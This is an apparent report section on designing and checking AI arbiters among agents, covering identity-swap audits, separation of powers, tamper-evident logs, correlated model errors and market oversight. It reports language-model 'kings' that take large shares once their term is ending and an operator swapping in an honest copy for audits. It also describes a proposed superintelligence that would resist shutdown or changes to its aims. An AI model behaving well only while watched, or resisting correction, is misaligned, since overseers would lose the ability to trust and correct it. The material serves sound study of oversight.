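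But abuse wasn't inevitable. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every run with an ordinary king. In Borah's examples of GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. Agents knew how many rounds remained, so the kings may have held back at least partly to earn more. An arbiter that behaves well while it expects to stay in charge may behave differently when its operator is about to replace it.

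The models seem to fail even though they understand the game. When Borah tested six models separately, they chose the more profitable long-term strategy over immediate gain 92–96% of the time. GPT-4o mini also identified a sustainable amount to take in every test question, but its pool collapsed within a round or two under a king.

Five runs per version is a small sample, and Borah turned off deliberate randomness in the models, so repeated runs may have been very similar. Newer models may also behave differently. The king was a competitor who earned money from the pool, so the results apply best to arbiters that use the resource they allocate, since others have less reason to seize it.

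### An identity-swap test

Favouritism is hard to see in ordinary results, because an owner may win often simply because it brings good cases. An identity-swap test separates an owner's name from the merits of the case. To test whether an arbiter favours owner A over owner B:

1. Collect past or invented disputes between two parties, and remove everything that identifies the parties.
2. For each dispute, toss a coin to decide which side gets A's name. Give the other side B's name.
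3. Randomise the order of the two sides as well, because language models may favour whichever comes first.
4. Run each case once on a copy of the arbiter, without putting the ruling into effect.
5. Count how often the side with A's name wins.

If the names don't matter, A's side should win about 50% of the time, even if most of the disputes have an obvious winner. If the true rate with favouritism is *p*, the number of cases needed is roughly:

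*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the favouritism, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| How often A's side wins | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |

If A's side wins at least 418 or at most 362 of 780 cases, the auditor should investigate. At two seconds per case, the test takes 26 minutes, so an operator could repeat it after every change to the model or its instructions. Each repetition adds a chance of a false alarm, so after a positive result the auditor should run a second test on new cases.

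An auditor can detect favouritism from far fewer cases by checking only the close ones. Suppose names affect only the closest tenth of disputes, and A's side wins 75% of those. A's side then wins 52.5% of all disputes, and the auditor needs about 3,100 cases to detect the favouritism. If the auditor can pick out the close cases in advance, about 30 of them are enough.

The test can miss favouritism when the arbiter recognises an owner by something other than its name, such as its writing style or the type of job it runs. It also can't detect a rule that favours one owner without naming it. If the rules give priority to jobs that need at least 64 processors, and only one owner runs such jobs, swapping the names doesn't change the result. The test also misses invented bids, because they change what the winners pay but not who wins.

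The operator could also cheat by providing an honest copy for testing and using a different arbiter for real disputes. The auditor therefore needs either a way to confirm that the tested version is the one used for real disputes, or permission to submit test cases that the arbiter can't distinguish from real ones.

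## Limiting the arbiter's power

Anyone who appoints a second arbiter to watch the first has to decide who will watch the second. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the men guarding his wife. If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. Giving each guard several posts doesn't solve this, because a guard may not have the capacity to cover them all.

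Hurwicz argued that the chain can end in several ways. Devices can do some of the guarding, as when spikes at an unauthorised car park exit burst a driver's tyres. Some officials are honest and have the power to discipline those below them. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, which gives the supervisor a reason to act. Selfish officials may also enforce the rules if it helps their careers. In one of his examples, senior judicial officials set up a sting against an agency whose members were taking bribes and passing a share upwards.

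Each answer works only under certain conditions. Someone has to install the device and keep it working, and an honest official needs power as well as good intentions. Voters need to notice the abuse, care about it and be free to vote. Owners of AI agents may not care enough if a biased rule costs each of them only a few dollars. Hurwicz accepted that some rules fail, and gave Prohibition as a possible example.

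He also described three guards in a circle. Guard 1 protects a treasure and checks on guard 3, guard 2 checks on guard 1, and guard 3 checks on guard 2. This works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest. If it isn't, guard 1 could steal the treasure and guard 2 could stay silent. Guard 3 should then punish guard 2, but the only guard who could punish guard 3 for doing nothing is the thief. The circle still works if either guard 2 or guard 3 is honest. Three arbiters that audit each other would have the same weakness.

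Rules that produce an equilibrium still need enforcement, because equilibrium usually means only that no agent gains by switching to another move the rules allow. VCG gives agents no reason to misreport their values, but it doesn't stop an operator from inventing bids. Hurwicz considers enforcement successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than following them, and that has to hold for the arbiter's operator too.

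### Separating rule-making, execution and judgment

An operator that holds all three powers can change a weight in its own favour, apply it and dismiss any complaint. If different parties hold these powers, several of them must cooperate, or at least stay silent, for an abuse to succeed. Fixing a bad rule also takes more than one party, so corrections are slower. Separation achieves little if one company employs everyone involved, or if the same language model does all three jobs.

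Three recent designs divide these powers among agents, software and people. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of agents with different owners. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a broader system called the NetX Enterprise Framework. For *Agoran*, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built a marketplace where agents negotiate over mobile network capacity.

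| Design | Rules | Execution | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Agents vote on rules for each task, within limits set by people | Software works within those rules | A panel of people |
| NetX framework | A legislative branch sets the limits of each mission | Agents work inside protected hardware | A separate branch checks results and sends disputes to a voting body |
| Agoran | A language model looks up existing regulations and contracts | A language model monitors the network and issues instructions | A language model flags bad behaviour, and software issues warnings, fines or credits |

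In AgentCity, agents write their rules as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. A proposal needs five sponsors, and 60% of agents must vote on it. Software rejects any proposal that breaks the constitution, which only people can amend. Agents therefore decide what work to do but not how the system evaluates them.

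Ruan and Zhang had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. Their main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. The design also relies on four "clerk" agents that can't vote but have considerable influence, including one that coordinates the debate and another that supplies the evidence before it starts. Rehm's fishing experiment showed that ballot design can change how agents vote, so a clerk could affect the result without voting. Ruan and Zhang assume the clerks can be trusted and leave corrupt clerks to future work.

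The NetX framework is at an earlier stage. It aims to prevent what Ruan calls a "logic monopoly", in which an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. The design creates more than sixty institutions and separates overseers from those they oversee. A blockchain is available for prototyping, but the contracts that would hold the three powers are still on a list of tasks for contributors. Ruan's comparison table gives the framework's empirical validation as "None (theoretical framework)".

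Agoran is the only one of the three with substantial test results. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues ran it on a 5G network at a single site, with three slices and three devices. In each of four phases, the agents agreed on how to divide resources after one round of negotiation, and the network used 8.3% less radio capacity than under a fixed allocation. The legislative model answered all 50 test questions about spectrum rules correctly when it could search the documents, while the same model without access to them answered 8% correctly. Warnings from the judicial branch moved toxic agents about 20% closer to the group's position and added at most 0.4 seconds to the median negotiation.

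These results show that the branches can do their jobs, but the experiments didn't test whether one branch could stop another from abusing its power. Each negotiating agent, including the mediator, contains its own three branches, and a single orchestrator makes the final choice, so the branches work more like advisers than separate powers.

Agoran's judicial branch could even discourage objections to the mediator. In one test, it wrongly flagged 1 of 180 messages from neutral agents as toxic. When the innocent agents were merely disagreeable, it wrongly flagged 12 of 180. Agoran also calculates a trust score for each agent:

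trust = 0.15 × satisfaction + 0.85 × coherence

One-third of the satisfaction part of the score depends on choosing the offer the mediator recommends, so an agent that rejects it loses 5% of the maximum score even if the mediator is wrong. The penalty is small, but a check on the mediator shouldn't penalise disagreement at all.

### Published rules and tamper-evident logs

Published rules let an owner check whether a ruling followed them, and a log lets an auditor replay it. The log is useful only if the operator can't quietly rewrite it. A Merkle tree is a common way to make changes visible:

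1. The arbiter computes a hash of each ruling. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the ruling changes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a new hash for each pair.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the Merkle root, remains.
4. It publishes the root somewhere the operator can't alter, perhaps once an hour.

If the operator later edits a ruling, the log no longer matches the published root. An owner can also prove that a ruling was in the log without seeing the other rulings. For a log of 1,000 rulings, the proof needs only about ten hashes.

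In AgentCity, an agent must publish the root for its record of a task before anyone evaluates the work, so it can't invent a better record afterwards. An arbiter could likewise publish the root for its rules and evidence before ruling. That would expose an operator that changed a rule for one case and then changed it back.

A log can't show that an entry was true when the arbiter wrote it. Ruan and Zhang assume that their logging software records events faithfully. A log can also omit a case, so each agent should get a numbered receipt for every case it submits. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues suggest signing messages in Agoran with a method such as HMAC, which uses a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Either could have produced the signature, so it can't prove to an outside auditor which one did. A signature that only the sender can produce avoids this problem.

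Openness also has drawbacks. Detailed rules help agents stay just below a threshold, and published bids help them collude. An operator can reduce collusion by publishing only the roots and giving the full log to an auditor, but then owners have to trust the auditor.

### Appeal

An appeal lets an agent challenge a mistake without proving that the arbiter is corrupt, but a second hearing doesn't necessarily make rulings more accurate. If two arbiters each err independently in 10% of cases, and the second rehears every case and replaces the first one's ruling, 10% of the final rulings are still wrong.

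A majority vote among three such arbiters errs only if at least two of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

An appeal system can reach the same accuracy with fewer rulings by calling the third arbiter only when the first two disagree. They disagree in 18% of cases, so the average case needs 2.18 rulings instead of 3.

The operator can save more by discouraging weak appeals. Suppose winning a case is worth $90, a second arbiter decides appeals, and an agent that appeals pays a deposit, which it gets back only if it wins. An agent that deserved to lose has a 10% chance of winning by mistake, so appealing gains it $9 on average, minus 90% of the deposit. With any deposit above $10, it would lose money on average. An agent that deserved to win has a 90% chance of winning its appeal and would still gain on average with a deposit of several hundred dollars. A deposit of $15 or $20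 is therefore enough to discourage weak appeals without discouraging justified ones. If only wronged agents appealed, 1% of final rulings would be wrong.

Real agents won't always know whether they deserve to win, and small owners may not be able to afford a deposit. Every appeal also delays the final result, so the arbiter has to decide whether its first ruling takes effect in the meantime. Letting it take effect is risky if nobody can undo it.

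### Panels that make the same mistakes

These calculations all assume that the arbiters err independently. If three arbiters always err together, the majority errs in 10% of cases, the same as a single arbiter, and appeals never correct a mistake.

Most real panels will be somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If each errs with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

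probability that both err = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that one model's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation between pairs isn't enough to determine how often a majority of three arbiters is wrong. With a correlation of 0.26 and error rates of 10%, the majority could be wrong in 3.3% to 10% of cases, depending on how often all three err at once. The table assumes that all three arbiters behave as one in a share *ρ* of cases and err independently in the rest.

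| Correlation | Two arbiters both err | Majority of three errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The three middle values come from measurements of language models. The first two are from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models by reading their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Yet pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, and a second way of reading the models gave a slightly higher rate across families than within them. The individual models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their diversity.

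The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *k* = 9 judges, the result was 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

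Other studies found similar overlaps on different tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate.
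- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Typical values for human forecasters are 0.1–0.3.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, 7.9% of coding tasks and 12.7% of science questions that required a written answer. A vote can't choose the correct answer if none of the models gave it. The mathematics figure is based on only 17 shared failures, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Newer models will fail on fewer of these problems, but their failures may still overlap.

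None of these studies tested rulings on disputes between agents, where the correlations could differ. An operator can measure the correlations by giving each candidate arbiter the same past cases with known answers. The operator should then compare the panel with its best member, because the panel may cost more and rule less accurately.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could similarly ask two arbiters whether A has a better case than B, and separately whether B has a better case than A. In the study, this kind of check exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It misses cases where both models consistently favour the wrong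 side.

A panel gains more from a member that works differently from the others, such as a fixed rule, a simulation or a person. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0–5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models.

### Rotation

Rotating arbiters makes it harder for an owner to build up influence over any one of them. Suppose a pool has 15 arbiters and an owner has won over two. If the system picks one arbiter at random for each case, the owner gets a friendly one 13% of the time. If it picks a random panel of three, the owner has a friendly majority 3% of the time. With five friendly arbiters, these figures rise to 33% and 24%.

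This protection disappears if all 15 arbiters are copies of one model, because a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Rotating arbiters also know less about the system they are ruling on. An arbiter that knows its term is about to end has less to lose, like the kings in Borah's shared-pool game.

In AgentCity, no human adjudicator may be the only approver for more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Adjudicators also can't judge cases that involve their own agents. The recommended panel has seven members, and removing one takes five votes, so three allies can block a removal.

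Each adjudicator posts a deposit equal to the value at stake divided by the size of the panel. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67–80% of that value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But for a panel of seven, the cost is five deposits, or 71% of the value, so an owner that could gain the full value would still keep 29% of it. Bribery would cost even less if adjudicators thought they might not be caught. A selfish adjudicator who expected a 50% chance of losing the deposit would accept half as much, which would reduce the total cost to 36%. To deter bribery, the deposits have to reflect both what the briber could gain and the chance of detection.

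### Rival arbiters and the right to leave

The right to leave limits how badly an arbiter can treat an owner. If moving to a fair rival costs $120 and the owner expects to stay for another year, the arbiter can overcharge by up to $10 a month before leaving becomes worthwhile. Lowering the cost of moving reduces the possible overcharge, and the most useful way to do this may be to let agents take their reputation and case history with them in a form other arbiters can verify.

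Competition can also make rulings worse. If the agent that brings a complaint chooses the arbiter, arbiters can win business by favouring complainants. Both sides should therefore agree on an arbiter, or on a way to choose one, before a dispute starts. An offender could also leave to escape a sanction, so leaving shouldn't cancel existing debts or open cases.

Some resources can't have rival arbiters. Two arbiters that each approve spending from the same budget can overspend it, and an antenna can point in only one direction at a time. Owners can leave the arbiter of such a resource only by giving up the resource, so they need the power to replace the arbiter instead.

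### Human approval of high-impact rulings

A person can stop a harmful ruling before it takes effect, which matters most when the ruling can't be reversed. But people can review only a small share of cases. In the earlier example with 20 agents, the arbiter gets about 680 cases an hour. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 12 an hour, or less than 2%.

The operator therefore needs a threshold above which a ruling requires approval, such as $1,000. An arbiter could get around it by splitting a $5,000 payment into ten $500 rulings. To prevent this, the threshold should apply to the total that one owner gains or loses over a day or a week.

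Reviewers also need to see evidence that the arbiter didn't select. If they see only its summary, they may approve whatever it recommends. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their human panel would become a rubber stamp without enough competent members acting in good faith. Their design allows software to freeze suspicious work before the panel meets. This is safer than waiting for the panel's approval, but a false alarm halts honest agents until someone is available to review it.

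### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, for a long time. She identified eight principles that the successful ones tended to follow, and Ruan and Zhang plan to use them to evaluate AgentCity. Three apply directly to an arbiter:

- **Monitoring:** Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are either users themselves or accountable to them.
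- **Graduated sanctions:** Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of violations.
- **Dispute settlement:** Users and officials can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply, close to where they arise.

The first principle offers a way out of the regress. Users suffer when a monitor fails, so they have a reason to watch it, like the voters in Hurwicz's argument. They also need the power to replace it. AgentCity has monitoring software, escalating sanctions and a human panel for disputes. But the clerk that inspects the process is built into the system and agents can't vote it out, which is a weakness by Ostrom's standard.

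Some evidence suggests that these principles matter. Ruan and Zhang report that in Ostrom's experiments with people, groups achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own sanctions. People also followed rules they had made themselves more often than identical rules imposed from outside. In a replication, language-model agents achieved 100% with agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only communicate. This suggests that an arbiter for such agents shouldn't rely on discussion alone.

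Another difference is that members of Ostrom's communities, such as fishers who share a lake, often know one another and expect to stay for years, while an AI agent may exist for an hour. The agent's owner is more likely to be a long-term user, so the owner, rather than the agent, should be able to question a monitor or vote to replace it.

### When fewer checks are better

Every check adds delay and cost, and each new office can itself be captured. Suppose three offices must approve a ruling, and each wrongly blocks 5% of good rulings. If they err independently, they block about 14% of good rulings. Letting each office act alone avoids that delay but is more dangerous. If each independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one can abuse its power is about 14%. A new office should usually be able to pause or reopen a ruling, but not make one by itself.

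Checks also need funding, because an underfunded auditor may depend on the operator it is supposed to check. Ruan and Zhang project that AgentCity's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 under its default settings. They say people would have to adjust the settings to balance the budget.

In the earlier table, with a correlation of 0.26, going from one arbiter to three cuts the error rate from 10% to 4.7% but requires two extra rulings. The panel is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong ruling costs more than about 38 times as much as making one. It probably isn't worthwhile for a dispute over which agent edits a draft first, but it almost certainly is for a large payment.

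A simple arbiter is usually better if:

- its rulings are easy to undo, or each can cause only limited harm
- it applies a fixed rule that anyone can run again to check the result
- neither it nor its operator gains from the outcome
- it can't change its own rules or give itself resources

AURA, the arbiter in the 5G experiment, comes close to this. It can't propose changes, and it rules by fixed limits and priorities. An operator could check its rulings with a log and a second copy of the program, without a panel or a court. Whoever sets the limits and priorities holds the remaining power, so the operator should record every change to them and let the affected owners object before it takes effect.

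## Arbiters for markets of agents with many owners

A company that runs its own agents can appoint an arbiter, change its rules and switch it off. Nobody has that authority over all the agents on the open internet. Agents join and leave, their owners fall under different laws, and an agent may be able to avoid a ruling by trading elsewhere. An arbiter's authority there has to come from a contract, a platform's terms of use, a government or, in the most extreme proposal, overwhelming power.

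### When nobody has appointed the arbiter

The Australian government-funded study *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how much governance the owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, much as airlines and national regulators do for international flights. In an open environment, agents deal with strangers and no common rules bind them all.

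One of their examples is a coffee order that lists a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent has broken a rule, and each owner can say its own agent acted correctly. Under federated governance, the owners can agree beforehand on what the terms mean and who settles disputes, but owners who are strangers may not have agreed on either.

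Such disputes may still be uncommon, because many agents that trade for companies deal with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates. Reid and colleagues report that both deal mostly with humans.

### Fencing off a market

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose designing a market for agents before one develops by accident. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call such a market a "sandbox economy". They expect that, without intervention, it will develop unplanned and be so closely connected to the human economy that a crash among agents could spread there. The precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US shares.

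In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a different danger. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent can do all those tasks. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth write the report. A developer who tests each agent separately would miss what the group can do.

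Both papers propose partly insulating the market from the outside world. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before they had any effect outside the market. A separate currency would also help, because overseers could control its exchange for ordinary money.

Insulation makes a market less useful, and a market that can't affect anything outside itself is useless. Agents could also send people more actions than they can check. One company can't insulate the market alone, because if one platform restricts its agents and another doesn't, owners who want fewer restrictions can use the second.

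Inside the fenced-off market, equal-budget auctions would divide shared resources. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes also charging agents for harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. The fee is hard to set because some duplication is useful.

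### Identity and reputation across owners

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that a market admit an agent only if its cryptographic identity is linked to a verified legal owner, so that agents cannot escape sanctions under new names. The same rule would apply to any agent that an admitted agent creates.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes how an agent could carry its record between platforms. The agent has a decentralised identifier, which lets it prove with a cryptographic key that it is the same agent everywhere. It also collects verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it:

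1. A marketplace signs a statement that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales.
2. The agent stores the statement.
3. A buyer's agent on another platform checks the signature. It relies on the statement only if it trusts the marketplace.

With this method, a buyer has to decide whether to trust the credential's issuer instead of the seller. Websites solved a similar problem with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure connections. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because an issuer can't reliably notify everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit long-running agents well.

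Owners may not want to reveal who they are in every deal. AI Frontiers describes an identifier that, like a car's number plate, means little to a stranger but lets a registry trace the person responsible. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it, could protect other details. For example, a buyer's agent could show that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget, which a seller might use to raise the price.

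Reputation systems also have to cope with Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. An owner could register four agents and have three of them praise the fourth. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 each. A simple count of favourable reviews is almost meaningless when each person has that many agents, though the ratio doesn't prove an attack. A proof of personhood, such as an iris scan or confirmation by people already in the system, would let the arbiter count all of one person's agents together.

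A reputation system has to resist fake reviews. It also has to reward honest criticism, because language models that summarise reviews tend to give praise too much weight. According to Reid and colleagues, no system in use in August 2026 did both.

### Circuit breakers and machine-speed oversight

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when activity looks dangerous. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes local measures first, such as higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents can act. The last resort is to pause all non-essential activity until overseers have found the cause.

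The paper proposes keeping the thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. But owners then can't check whether a halt was justified. The arbiter could publish in advance a hash of the threshold combined with a random number, so that agents can't guess the threshold, and reveal the threshold and the number after the halt.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators then freeze accounts or transactions and collect evidence. People decide only complex, new or high-stakes cases.

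Suppose a market has a million transactions a day, the overseers flag 1% of them, and the adjudicators pass 1% of those to people. That leaves 100 cases, or about eight hours' work for a reviewer who handles 12 an hour. If a crisis raises the share of flagged transactions to 20%, there are 2,000 cases, or about 167 hours' work. The design therefore depends on whether the frozen transactions can safely wait.

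*Distributional AGI Safety* would also give AI judges a direct role in payments. When the work is a written report, an AI judge would pass or fail it, and a smart contract would release or withhold the money accordingly. Agents would also post a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose the deposit if an AI overseer found malice or negligence. Anyone who could mislead the judge could take money directly, so the paper calls for independent providers and strict testing.

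### What exists and what is only a design

*Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of its measures still need development. The table compares the parts of the two proposals with what Reid and colleagues found in 2026.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated market | Test environments in development | A working market with controlled links to the human economy |
| Identity | Technical standards, and payment schemes that recognise agents | A widely trusted issuer and reliable withdrawal of credentials |
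| Auctions | Automated advertising auctions, mostly without language models | Equal-budget auctions for people's own agents |
| Reputation | Early registries | Protection against fake identities and inflated praise |
| Circuit breakers | Limits on single agents, and trading halts in financial markets | A way to halt agents across platforms, and legal protection for whoever does it |
| Machine-speed oversight | Monitoring tools for use within one organisation or platform | Monitoring across platforms, and a body to run it |

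Most of the missing parts need agreement between organisations more than new technology. Card networks already bind merchants and banks by contract and have procedures for disputed payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, therefore didn't have to create an authority from nothing. It lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase.

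*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots with a narrow purpose, such as running a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. These would test the mechanisms, but because each has an obvious organiser, they would reveal less about whether strangers would accept an arbiter.

### Courts, regulators and private arbitration

Human institutions already settle disputes between strangers. Courts can seize assets, and a losing party can't simply opt out. But courts are slow, and their power mostly ends at national borders.

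Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem of speed with a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't reverse the deal alone, so its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

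A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. A cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel. Cooling-off periods suit purchases of goods that have not yet shipped, but they do not help once data has leaked, and they would make it impossible to sell an hour of processor time that starts immediately.

Courts may also struggle to decide who was at fault. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that traditional legal remedies assume that actions can be understood and that decisions are made at human speed. It describes proposals to reduce the liability of companies that log and disclose what their agents do, and others to require AI models to follow the law.

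When agents cause harm, the fault might lie in the model, the software around it, the owner's instructions, another agent's attack or the interaction itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as one legal entity, like a company. A claimant would then not have to identify the agent that caused the harm. But unlike a company, a loose group of agents may have no assets with which to pay damages, so the idea would need deposits or compulsory insurance. It also doesn't cover agents that act independently and cause harm together, as when thousands of shopping agents all switch to the same supplier and set off a price spiral.

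Insurers could do some of a regulator's work by charging more for risky agents and refusing to cover those without basic controls. They are likely to do this well only for harms they would have to pay for.

Private arbitration is the human institution closest to the arbiters in this report. The parties choose an arbitrator in their contract, and under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in most countries enforce arbitration rulings made abroad, with limited exceptions. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements between agents' owners name the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and the period in which large deals can be cancelled. It is unclear whether courts would enforce a ruling that software made without a human arbitrator. Arbitration also generally binds only those who agreed to it.

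A sensible arrangement lets a software arbiter freeze a disputed transaction for a limited time and leaves the final decision to people if the stakes justify it. A regulator can set rules for those who never signed a contract. For small disputes, the software's ruling will usually be final in practice, because going to court would cost more than the owner could recover.

### What official and standards bodies had said by late 2026

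By late 2026, official work dealt more with identifying and monitoring agents than with settling disputes between them. Early that year, the US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers international standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that identity (who an agent is) and authorisation (what it may do) were a key focus.

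ITU lists secret collusion, cascading errors and self-replicating "agent worms" among the risks when agents interact. Its *AI Standards for Global Impact* adds identity spoofing, such as a malicious drone posing as a member of a swarm. *Governing AI Agents*, from the Indian research centre CeRAI, identifies cross-border disputes as a governance problem and calls for standards for tracing actions to agents. The study by Reid and colleagues identifies gaps that no existing organisation can close alone, though it isn't government policy and makes no policy recommendations.

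The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, went furthest towards a general plan. It held a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that brought together 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, sets out five areas for action:

- **Identify:** Create standard IDs for agents and registries of models.
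- **Evaluate:** Test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude.
- **Monitor:** Watch continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** Share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** Use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

An arbiter would need most of these, since it can't rule fairly without knowing who acted and what happened. But none of the five is a procedure for settling disputes or a way to choose who settles them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a seminar that presented the plan as a "blueprint", but still listed which organisations should be responsible as a question for discussion.

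In *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman argues that Europe should lead in governing such interactions, and compares today's agents to ships and aircraft moving without rules to prevent collisions. The comparison supports shared rules for agents more clearly than it supports a shared arbiter.

### A superintelligent night-watchman

The most extreme proposal is an arbiter that nobody can refuse. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, whose only job is to keep the peace. The term "night-watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

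In the essay's scenario, the United States and China race to build superintelligence after researchers have largely learned how to make AI trustworthy. The author still expects this world to be dangerous. A small group could release an engineered virus if many people have powerful AI. If only a few have it, a country that is falling behind might start a war before its rival becomes unbeatable.

The night-watchman would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crimes and disputes to governments. It would first warn an aggressor that an attack would fail, then destroy the weapons if necessary, without injuring people. It would block or inspect any rival superintelligence. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance.

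The author gives three reasons to favour this arbiter. The major powers might all accept it because they gain from peace. It would protect humanity through a dangerous period. And because its role is narrow, it would leave larger decisions for later. The powers would first negotiate its written duties, then inspect its training to confirm that it follows them and has no back door. Amending or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules wouldn't name those powers, since different countries may be major powers in a century.

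Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to space colonies. News of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so punishment would come too late. Every colony would therefore have its own night-watchman, which would prevent a few catastrophic acts. It could also enforce contracts between colonies when the parties asked.

Making a rule hard to change protects it from tampering but also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Forethought accepts that a code that is too broad and rigid could prevent moral progress, while one that is too easy to change could let dangerous actors rewrite it. It suggests careful reflection before anyone locks in the code, though this may be hard to arrange during an arms race.

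**Legitimacy.** Readers of the night-watchman essay objected that "keeping the peace" is too vague. One asked what the system would do if China sent police to make arrests in Taiwan, or if a group facing genocide tried to secede. The author admits that China might demand an exception for Taiwan. Another reader noted that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they were available. The plan also needs major powers to agree to it, although its rules would bind everyone else.

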